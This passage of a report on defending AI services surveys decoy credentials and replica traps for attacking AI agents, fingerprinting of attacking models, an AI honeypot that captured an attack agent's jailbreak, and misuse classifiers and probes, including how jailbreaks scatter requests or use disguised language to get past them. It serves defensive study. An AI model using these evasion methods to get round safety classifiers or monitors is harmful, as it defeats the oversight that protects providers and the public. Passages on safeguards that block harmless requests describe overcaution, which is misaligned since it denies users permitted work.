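This weakens the main argument for planted tripwires, that no honest user has a reason to touch them. An employee with a working key would rarely try another one from a debugging page. But an agent might use any credential in its context to finish the task, and the text may not mark which one is wrong. The same could happen with fake keys in a code repository once employees' coding agents search it.

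Even a small error rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles 10,000 agent sessions a day, ten of them hostile, and its trap catches 95% of the hostile ones. If one honest agent in 100 takes the bait, the trap produces about 100 false alarms a day and only about 9% of its alerts are correct. If one honest agent in 10,000 takes it, the trap produces about one false alarm a day and about 90% of its alerts are correct. Ghifiardi's single case isn't enough to determine which rate is closer to the truth. Ghifiardi recommends treating an agent's use of bait as strong but inconclusive evidence of an attack, and choosing responses that staff can reverse.

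Bait is safer when legitimate agents have no reason to read it, but the first study found that attackers skip bait that is out of their way. A debugging page is a reasonable compromise only if the service's legitimate agents cannot reach it.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

A defender can let an attack continue against a replica instead of blocking it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for web applications. Before any attack, two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 prepare the decoys. One reads the application's code and lists up to ten places that look risky. The other designs fake pages and credentials, and hints that lead to them. Planning took 7 to 16 minutes and cost a little over $2 for a typical application.

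During an attack, fixed software called a router decides where each client's requests go. The router marks a client as suspect if it sends a known attack pattern or a burst of requests for missing pages. It confirms the client as an attacker if the client uses a fake credential, opens a decoy or aims an attack pattern at a place on the risk list. The router then sends all of that client's new requests to an isolated copy of the application, which has its own storage and a fake secret.

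The researchers tested two attackers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, neither of which knew the application's flaw in advance. ARTEX, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in these tests, is an open-source attack framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. The main benchmark had 40 tasks based on published web vulnerabilities, and the researchers built 20 more that were not used in the design.

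| Attacker and tasks | Real system compromised without decoys | Real system compromised with decoys | Attack succeeded only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

ARTEX still found working attacks in many of the runs, but those attacks hit the copy. The result of zero successes on the 40 tasks comes from 31 valid runs. Across both sets, ARTEX had a valid run against the decoys on 30 of the tasks it had solved without them. With zero successes on those 30 tasks, the true success rate could still be as high as 11.6%. In a more elaborate version, a model added decoys during the attack. Opus's successes fell from five to one, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

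The router typically confirmed ARTEX after five or six requests, within half a minute. It detected ARTEX from an attack pattern aimed at a listed risk in 28 of the 51 valid runs, and in the other 23 when ARTEX opened a decoy or a fake endpoint. Over half of the detections therefore didn't depend on a decoy or fake endpoint, which fits Ghifiardi's finding that a defender should watch the places an attacker has to visit.

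The planning agents listed the code that contained the actual flaw for only 22 of 39 applications. When they missed it, protection depended on ARTEX trying other things first. In one run, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to a nonexistent address before it opened a decoy.

The decoys also put false information into ARTEX's reports to its operator. Across both versions of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. In 20 of those 30 runs it had no working attack, and in five it had labelled some other item a decoy. Opus never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

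Roh and colleagues compared their system with no defence, but did not test refusing requests from confirmed attackers. Refusing them might have protected the real application equally well, although the defender would then learn less about the attack. Each attacker also had its own connection to the router, so the router never had to identify which requests came from the same visitor. Identifying them is much harder on the internet, where an attacker can come back from a new address.

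The test for false alarms was less demanding than Ghifiardi's. An automated crawler followed the application's links in 117 runs, and the router never confirmed it as an attacker. But the crawler didn't log in or search, and the test included no honest AI agents. The router never returns a confirmed client to the real application, so a false alarm would lock a legitimate user out.

### Identifying the model and its software

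Defenders who know what software is attacking them can link separate incidents and test their defences against the same software. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools, runs its commands and passes back the results. Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that an attacking agent can get past only by revealing information about itself. They named the method after the biblical password "shibboleth", which exposed strangers by their pronunciation.

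One decoy offers deployment keys through MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools, and requires each visitor to state which model it runs on. Agents often give false answers, usually the name of a retired model. Across three decoys, 32% of runs included at least one false name. The researchers' rule accepts the first name that has the right format and is not on a list of common false answers. It identified the model correctly in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for accepting the first answer.

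The decoy then asks for several pieces of writing, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, before it releases the keys. The software breaks the text into sequences of two to five characters and gives more weight to the unusual ones. The result is a list of numbers, f, that describes the agent's writing. Each known model m has a template Tₘ, the average of f over samples of its writing, and μ is the average over all the samples. The software chooses the model with the highest value of

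cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ),

which measures how closely two texts depart from the average in the same direction. A new model needs only a few samples and no retraining.

The test covered 15 models. From writing alone, the software identified the right model in 36% to 54% of runs, depending on the decoy and on whether it had seen the same task and harness before. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time. When the software used the declared name if it was valid and the writing otherwise, it was right in 90% to 92% of runs. Accuracy ranged from 79% for Hy3 to 100% for Grok-4.6.

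The harness leaves different traces. Some harnesses mask passwords before the model sees them, so a password that comes back shortened in a particular way points to a particular harness. Another decoy leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records both when the harness times out and whether several checks arrive together or one at a time. These traces identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs the evidence was clear-cut and the identification was always correct, while most of the others relied on weaker signs that the model could have produced. One of the four harnesses ran only with Claude Opus 5, so its results cannot separate the harness's traces from the model's.

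Pasquini and colleagues also instructed six models to give a false name. The models did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of identifying models by their writing barely changed, falling from 81% to 77%. A revised rule that accepts a declared name only when the defender has samples of that model's writing brought accuracy back up to 79%. However, all the false names in the test belonged to models for which the defender had no samples, the easiest case for that rule. The method also can't identify the person behind an attack, because many attackers can use the same model and harness.

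### A decoy AI service

Symantec ran a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI model. By the time the company published its findings on 21 October 2026, the decoy had logged more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026). Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reported that most were searches for usable models, attempts with stolen keys and probes for configuration files. The total therefore reflects how many outsiders look for free models, not how many attacking agents there were.

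One visitor, an attack program that needed a model to plan its actions, revealed far more. Its operators sent the decoy their complete instructions, believing a real model would carry them out. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval and covered scanning for targets, breaking into web applications, stealing databases and passwords, and installing cryptocurrency miners. The operators also sent about 74 tool definitions and a jailbreak that presented credential theft as routine development work. An agent's software has to send the model everything it needs to choose the next step, so the decoy received the plan behind the attack, whereas an ordinary honeypot records only the commands that reach it.

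A day later, the decoy received a request from a different address to decode a script that installed mining software. It recorded both requests and executed nothing, so its records show what the operators intended but not what they achieved elsewhere. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode'* notes that Symantec did not say how many attackers there were or how many break-ins succeeded.

Other decoys suggest that exposed models attract visitors quickly. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy that an internet scanning service found within three hours. Requests exploring its capabilities began an hour later, and it received more than 113,000 requests in a month, 23% of them aimed at AI systems. Some visitors only check whether a model answers. *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) reports that this harmless question appeared repeatedly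 in honeypot logs.

Visitors may also misstate what software they use, since the labels on requests are easy to fake. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes requests labelled as coming from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. To check the labels, the researchers sent their own Codex requests to their servers and confirmed that these had the same structure as the labelled requests.

### Stolen access and stolen weights

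Security companies call this theft of model access "LLMjacking". The thief either finds a model server that requires no password or steals a key to someone's paid account. Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a model-hosting program that requires no password by default. In June 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker using this kind of exposed server to run an automated hacking tool.

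Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that owners of stolen keys have faced fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) puts the highest at up to $1 million. One thief, who supplied a service that sells supposedly unlimited access to leading models for about $60 a month, made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. Thieves also stay anonymous, and if the provider bans the account, the victim loses it.

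A spending alarm detects the surge in use but can miss the small tests attackers run beforehand. One group tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. With a planted key, even one request that small triggers an alert. Defenders could therefore leave fake model keys where these groups search, as Grafana did with its Amazon keys.

The victim of access theft can revoke the key or close the server. The resale service announced several outages, probably because victims had done this. While the theft lasts, a commercial provider still runs the model, so its safeguards apply and it can examine the requests. An exposed private server may have neither safeguards nor useful logs. If the weights themselves are stolen, the owner has no key to revoke or server to close, and the thief, rather than the victim, pays to run the model.

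## Detecting known misuse patterns in conversations

The provider can check conversations with classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of known abuse. It can do this whether the customer is paying or using a stolen key. When a score passes a threshold, the service can refuse the request, raise an alert or both.

### One exchange, four checks

Suppose a customer pastes in a program's source code and asks the model for a way to break into computers that run it. The provider can check this exchange at four points.

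The first place to check for misuse is the prompt. An input classifier can stop the request before the customer receives anything, but it can use only the prompt, and the customer has to wait while it runs. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested an open classifier called Qwen3Guard, which took 0.19 seconds per prompt and cost about 13 cents per 1,000 prompts when it handled them one at a time.

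Next, an activation probe can score the model's internal states, as in the credential-leak prototype described earlier. The model computes these states anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. They estimated that a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. But a probe works only with the model it was trained on.

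An output classifier then checks the answer as the model produces it. The classifier can detect a harmful answer to a prompt that looked innocent, but the customer may have read the first few lines before it stops the rest. It also has to run repeatedly during a long answer.

Finally, the provider can review stored conversations offline, using larger and slower classifiers because nobody is waiting for a reply. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes offline monitoring as a way to find jailbreaks that customers are already using and to estimate how often new ones appear. Offline review happens too late to block the answer, but its findings can improve the other three checks.

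### Harmless messages that add up

A customer can also split a harmful request into small steps. Over an hour, they might ask when jewellers usually empty their display cases, which alarms small shops buy, and how long a security company takes to respond. Each question has an ordinary explanation, but together they suggest that the customer is planning a burglary.

A classifier that scores one message at a time would give all three messages low scores. Adding up the scores doesn't help, because the total also rises in any long, innocent conversation. Chauhan and Revankar could use a running total for leaked credentials because each reply revealed a measurable part of the secret. In the burglary example, the evidence is in how the questions fit together, so the classifier needs to score the conversation as a whole.

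Rereading a conversation from the beginning after every turn can take a lot of compute. For a 20-turn conversation, the classifier processes 210 turns' worth of text instead of 20. Providers can avoid most of this extra work by caching the classifier's intermediate results for text it has already processed.

Gradual attacks are harder to detect than short ones, even when the detector sees the whole conversation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on synthetic conversations that began with harmless or ambiguous security questions and became openly malicious. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 13.5% of these conversations and 8.6% of short attacks. The activation probe they chose missed 26% of the conversations and the same 8.6% of short attacks. Flash falsely flagged 20% of similar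 conversations that never became malicious, and the probe falsely flagged 11%.

An attacker can also spread the steps over several conversations or accounts, which no score for a single conversation can detect.

### Finding a short passage in a long prompt

Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, designed their probes to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. As Gemini processes a prompt, a layer in the middle of the model represents each token j as a list of numbers, xⱼ. A linear probe has a learned list of weights, w. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products to get a score for the token, and averages the scores over all n tokens in the prompt S:

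f(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ.

Training sets the weights so that harmful prompts tend to score high and harmless ones low.

The averaging can hide a harmful passage in a long prompt. As an invented example, suppose the passage has 50 tokens that score +5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alert when the average is above zero. In a 200-token prompt, the average is (250 − 150)/200 = 0.5, which triggers the alert. In a 900,000-token prompt, roughly the length of the researchers' long harmless examples, the average is −0.9997. It would be −1 without the harmful passage, so the passage barely changes the average and the probe raises no alert.

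An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. The benefit is limited because hundreds of thousands of small weights can still add up to more than a few large ones.

The researchers' solution, called MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum. A small neural network first converts each xⱼ into a new list, yⱼ. The probe has several scoring units, or heads, each with its own learned weights vₕ. Each head takes the highest score that any token receives, and the probe adds the results:

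f(S) = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ).

In the example above, the highest token score is +5 however long the prompt is. But a single harmless token that scores high by chance can raise the maximum. If this happens with one harmless token in ten million, a 900,000-token prompt has about a 9% chance of containing one.

As a compromise, the researchers settled on a probe that takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. This reduces the effect of any single odd token.

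| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with averaging | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Selected probe (ten-token runs) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first four detectors learned only from prompts that were not especially long. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive.

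### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe is cheap and a language model is usually better at judging unfamiliar cases, so Kramár and colleagues combined them in a cascade. The cascade has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and the probe's score f(S) determines what happens:

- if f(S) ≤ τ₁, the system treats the prompt as harmless
- if τ₁ < f(S) < τ₂, a language model decides
- if f(S) ≥ τ₂, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

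Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the language model and raises the cost.

Deferring about 8% of prompts from the probe to a language model gave a lower error than using either alone. A cascade of the probe and Flash also beat Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. If all prompts were equally long, running Flash on 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them, so the one-fiftieth figure probably comes from deferring fewer prompts or mostly short ones.

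Deferring even more prompts eventually made the results worse, because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong. On a set of known jailbreaks, for example, the selected probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. The error bars overlap at most settings, so the evidence that a cascade saves money is much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

"Error" is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. These weights make sense for a service where attacks are rare, but they can hide a serious weakness. The selected probe's error was only 2.6%, although it missed 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten to disguise their purpose. Flash missed 21% of them, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34%.

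The researchers conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to the defence. Google has nevertheless used the findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini, where they can detect many attackers who make less effort. The study covered only prompts, so it does not show how well such probes would work on the model's answers.

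### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's system checks both prompts and answers. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used a separate classifier for each. Anthropic trained both classifiers on examples that language models generated from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may help with. The rules permit help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons.

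Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also used 23.7% more computing power and refused an additional 0.38% of harmless requests. In a public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four obtained answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more.

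Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic later found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request through a longer text so that the input classifier did not flag it. They could also get the model to answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier did not process. These disguises made the model less capable, however. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another.

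The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. This cost 50% more, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it, and eventually replaced that with a linear probe. In the final version, the probe scores every exchange while the model is answering. If the score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scores the exchange too. The system then combines the two:

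z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Training the probe required some care. Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe must give a score at every token. A harmful exchange often begins with perfectly ordinary text, and standard training would teach the probe to treat such openings as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens to get a smoothed score, z̄ₜ, at each position t. They then weight the training error at that position by

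wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ),

where the sum covers all positions in the exchange. An opening that looks harmless gets almost no weight, so the probe pays little penalty for scoring it as harmless. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which teaches the probe to avoid such mistakes.

The table compares the four designs. A vulnerability is "high-risk" if one attack gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

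| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate for the final version comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that ended on 1 January 2026. The system scored real traffic without acting on it. For every million exchanges, the probe passed about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system would have refused 500. Anthropic's summary calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries, so some of the 500 refusals may have been correct.

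The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first version in 2025. But in the paper's table, the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Adding the probe therefore mainly reduced computation. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

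The red-team results are encouraging, but the counts are small. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the first design's rate, the same number of queries would have produced 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first design's rate. This combined result is better evidence for reading prompts and answers together than for any particular version.

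No participant found a single method that got answers to all eight questions from the final version with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. However, participants in the bounty programme had not found a method that got similarly detailed answers to all the questions from the two-stage cascade either. Outside that programme, experts used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, which are methods that work across most questions in a subject.

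### Newer Claude models

These tests cover weapons questions and models that are no longer at the top of Anthropic's range. Anthropic (2026) released its next major model in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In its launch announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned these safeguards to be cautious and they would sometimes stop harmless requests.

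Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a choice between starting with a very broad biology classifier and narrowing it later, or delaying the release until the company had a precise one. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, that model's safeguards block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that they allow some searches for software vulnerabilities. The 0.05% refusal rate on Sonnet 4.5 is therefore a poor guide to how often customers of the Fable models run into a classifier.

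On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and restored access on 1 July. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Mythos and described the jailbreak behind the government's response as potentially "narrow". This suggests that counting universal jailbreaks is too limited a measure of success, since a potentially narrow one led to the suspension of both models for more than two weeks.

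### From a new attack to a detection rule

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report covers models that might substantially help people with basic scientific training make weapons capable of mass casualties. It assumes that attackers will sometimes get past the real-time classifiers. The company also uses offline monitoring, pays $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and hires contractors to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked keys. It can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but a flaw that requires a new kind of defence may take weeks or months to fix.

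On this basis, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Limiting their availability matters only if interruptions are a serious obstacle to misuse. Anthropic assumed that a would-be weapons maker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and acknowledged that its protection is weaker against somebody who needs only a little help.

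Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, describe how Cisco turns a newly observed attack into a detection rule. Every night, software collects the previous day's research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports. It gives each reported attack a priority from 0 to 5:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E)/3.

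T is the priority of the attack technique, M the priority of the affected models, S the credibility of the source and E the ease of implementation. For example, a technique with T = 5 and E = 4 that works on a popular model (M = 4) but appears only in an unreviewed paper (S = 2) scores about 3.7. Analysts then examine the attacks that score above a threshold.

An analyst can add protection quickly by writing a signature, a rule that looks for particular combinations of words and characters. Cisco writes these in YARA, a format that security companies developed for recognising malware. Swanda had already used YARA rules in Vigil, the open-source tool whose canary check performed poorly in Gakh and Bahsi's tests. A signature is fast and predictable, but it detects only attacks that closely resemble the attack it was written for.

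Software applies a new attack technique to a collection of harmful requests to produce many synthetic variants, including conversations that build up over several turns. Cisco then trains a classifier on these variants so that it can recognise the attack in different wording.

Engineers then test both the signature and the classifier on stored prompts, comparing the new version's decisions with the old version's to find harmless requests that the new version would start blocking. The labels must be very accurate, because if 1% of the prompts labelled harmless are really attacks, the test cannot confirm a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

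Finally, Cisco runs the new version beside the old one. New classifiers run in shadow mode first, and customers move over gradually. The old version stays unchanged, so engineers can switch back immediately if something goes wrong. Signatures can go through this process quickly, but new classifiers take days or weeks.

Swanda and colleagues describe the process but don't measure how much it improves detection. Anthropic's report gives some evidence on synthetic variants. The company split about 16,000 red-team prompts into an earlier and a later half, had language models generate variants of the earlier attacks, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one or two hours, although deployment could add days.

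The new classifier also blocked more harmless science. On a set of advanced biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The gain may be smaller against a completely new kind of attack, because both halves of the data came from the same red-teaming effort and were probably similar.

### Specialised detectors and general models

A company without its own research team can buy or download a detector trained to recognise misuse, or ask a general language model whether a prompt is harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark from the French research centre CeSIA, and used it to compare the two approaches in January and February 2025. General models did better, with only an instruction to classify the prompt as harmful or benign.

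Several specialised detectors had learned to rely mostly on the form of a jailbreak rather than its content. They missed dangerous questions in plain language but flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe written in a jailbreak template. The study also found that general models often answered questions they had correctly classified as harmful, up to about 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A separate check can therefore be useful even when it uses the same model that answers the customer.

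The successor benchmark by Waibl and colleagues covers 33 systems from 17 developers, and its results are more mixed. The table shows some of them.

| Task | System | Type | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful prompts | Qwen3Guard | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Plain harmful prompts | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
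| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% |

On plain harmful prompts, the best specialised detectors now match the best general models and typically run about five times as fast. General models are still better at judging jailbreaks. On prompt injection, no general model caught more than 69.2% of attacks. However, the researchers had asked the models to look for harmful requests, and a more suitable instruction might have narrowed the gap.

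Newer or larger general models usually flagged fewer harmless prompts but rarely caught more attacks. The median system caught 11.6% of the attacks disguised with one family of techniques.

How bad Lakera Guard's 81.9% is depends partly on what the operator wants to detect. Waibl and colleagues count a harmless question inside a jailbreak as harmless, which is right for a filter that refuses requests. An investigator reviewing stored conversations might still want to see it, because few people put an innocent question in a jailbreak unless they are testing the safeguards. The operator would still need to know how many such prompts the service receives before asking staff to read the alerts.

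The benchmark also shows how synthetic test data can mislead. In an early run, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, well ahead of the other systems. A modified Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts, and the researchers suspect that the detector picked up on that model's style. After they had a different model paraphrase the prompts, the detector's score fell to 94%, while other systems' scores barely changed. Neither benchmark includes real customer traffic, and the newer one has no multi-turn attacks, so it cannot show which approach better detects the jeweller's burglar.

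### Running many probes at once

A provider may want separate probes for malware, weapons, fraud and many other kinds of misuse. Each probe takes little compute, but hundreds could take up memory and slow the model down. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) tested a way to run 1,000 probes beside Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model.

The system uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates the model's internal states into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Each probe is a short logical rule about a few of those features. For example, a spam rule might raise an alert if an offer appears anywhere in the text and the last token is not part of a personal address. The system computes only the features its rules use, and rules can share features.

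With all 1,000 probes running, the model kept 97% to 98% of its normal speed. With more conventional neural-network and autoencoder probes that read every layer and token, it kept only 66% to 81%. The logical rules explain only part of this advantage, since simple linear probes kept 95% to 96% using the same method of processing each layer as it runs. However, the linear probes needed about ten times as much memory for their weights and produced no rules an engineer could read.

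The readable rules averaged 80.5% accuracy across 24 classification tasks, against 83.8% for the best conventional activation probes. They did well when the presence of certain concepts decided the answer, as in spam detection. On tasks that depend on relationships between statements, they fell 5.6 percentage points behind a probe that used all 16,000 features of one layer. That could be a problem for misuse detection, where the difference between a security lesson and an attack may depend on how the same concepts are related.

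Some of the 1,000 probes were synthetic stand-ins used to measure speed, and the accuracy tests used standard text benchmarks instead of real misuse. GateWatch shows that running many probes is practical, but someone still has to train and test a good probe for each kind of abuse.

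## Detecting coordinated copying across many accounts

A classifier that scores one conversation at a time has little to go on when a rival company copies a model through distillation, because most of the questions are ones that honest customers also ask. The company sends a large set of questions to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict the saved answers one token at a time. For a question x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student to reduce

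−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. As the sum falls, the student answers more like the teacher. No weights leave the provider's servers at any point.

A student model improves more when it trains on more answers. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, trained a small model that could solve only 3.5% of school maths problems. Its score rose by 7.5 percentage points after 1,000 questions and answers, 10.4 after 3,000 and 15.9 after 10,000. The answers came from an existing dataset, not a live teacher, and a frontier lab would need far more of them. But a distiller who spreads 10,000 questions over 50 accounts sends only 200 from each.

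### What the campaigns looked like

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

In Anthropic's example of the prompts, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with real data and complete reasoning. Any business customer might write that, but the prompt stood out because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

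Other evidence also exposed the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in matching patterns at coordinated times. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the operation harder to recognise, but the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

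Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts when Anthropic banned them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese labs. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak it sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, and it added the same instruction to each request. A limit on individual accounts might catch that campaign, but it would not catch Moonshot's, which forwarded almost 300,000 genuine requests from Moonshot's own customers through 5,380 accounts over ten days, or fewer than six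 per account per day.

Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, but Alibaba had a second pool ready. Anthropic now tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation and act against the whole operation, instead of banning accounts one by one.

### Scoring accounts together

A provider first has to decide which accounts belong together. Suppose, using invented figures, that it gives a pair of accounts 3 points for sharing a payment card, 2 for near-identical prompts, 2 for closely matched timing and 1 for using the same network range. It links any pair with at least 4 points. Accounts A and B share a card and a prompt template, so they score 5. B and C share a template and timing, so they score 4. A and C share only the template, but both are linked to B, so all three form one cluster. Chaining links this way catches accounts that share no payment card with the others,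 but one mistaken link can also pull in an honest customer.

Suppose the cluster has 100 accounts. An ordinary account sends an average of 30 requests a day about some narrow skill, with a standard deviation of 10, and the provider flags any account that exceeds 60. Each account in the cluster sends 40, so together they send 4,000, while 100 ordinary accounts would average 3,000. If ordinary accounts act independently, the standard deviation of their total is 10 × √100 = 100. A group limit set three standard deviations above average, like the individual limit, is 3,300. The cluster's total is ten standard deviations above average, so it exceeds the group limit even though every account is well below its own.

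This works only if the provider chose the cluster for reasons other than the request counts, because the busiest 100 accounts out of a million will always have a high total. The assumption of independence is even less reliable, since a hundred students with the same homework due the next day could easily send the same 4,000 requests.

### Finding groups by what they ask

Careful distillers can hide the payment and network links between their accounts, so Khilar tested how well a provider could detect them from the text of their requests alone. The test used real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and treated each internet address as an account. In each test group, Khilar replaced 50 accounts with simulated distillers that sent about as many messages as the other accounts.

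The monitor turns each account's messages into a list of numbers that represents their topics, and compares it with the previous four weeks of traffic. The result, y, records how the account differs from the usual traffic. The monitor then searches for a group of accounts that differ in the same direction, and raises an alarm if the group is more distinctive than nearly all the groups found in past weeks.

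An early version gave more weight to accounts with large departures. Mixing ordinary prompts into each account makes its departure smaller, and that was enough to defeat it. The revised version compares accounts a and b by

(yₐ · y_b) / (|yₐ| |y_b|),

after removing any drift common to all accounts. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the direction, which the ordinary prompts change much less. Khilar froze both designs and ran them once on 17 weeks of data that had played no part in the design.

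| What the accounts sent | Early version raised an alarm | Revised version raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from a maths dataset | 86% | 100% |
| Half dataset questions, half ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% |
| Ordinary prompts with extra maths | 0% | 4% |
| An honest benchmark test from ten accounts | 87% | 100% |
| An honest benchmark test from three accounts | 88% | 34% |
| Nothing unusual | 1.8% | 1.9% |

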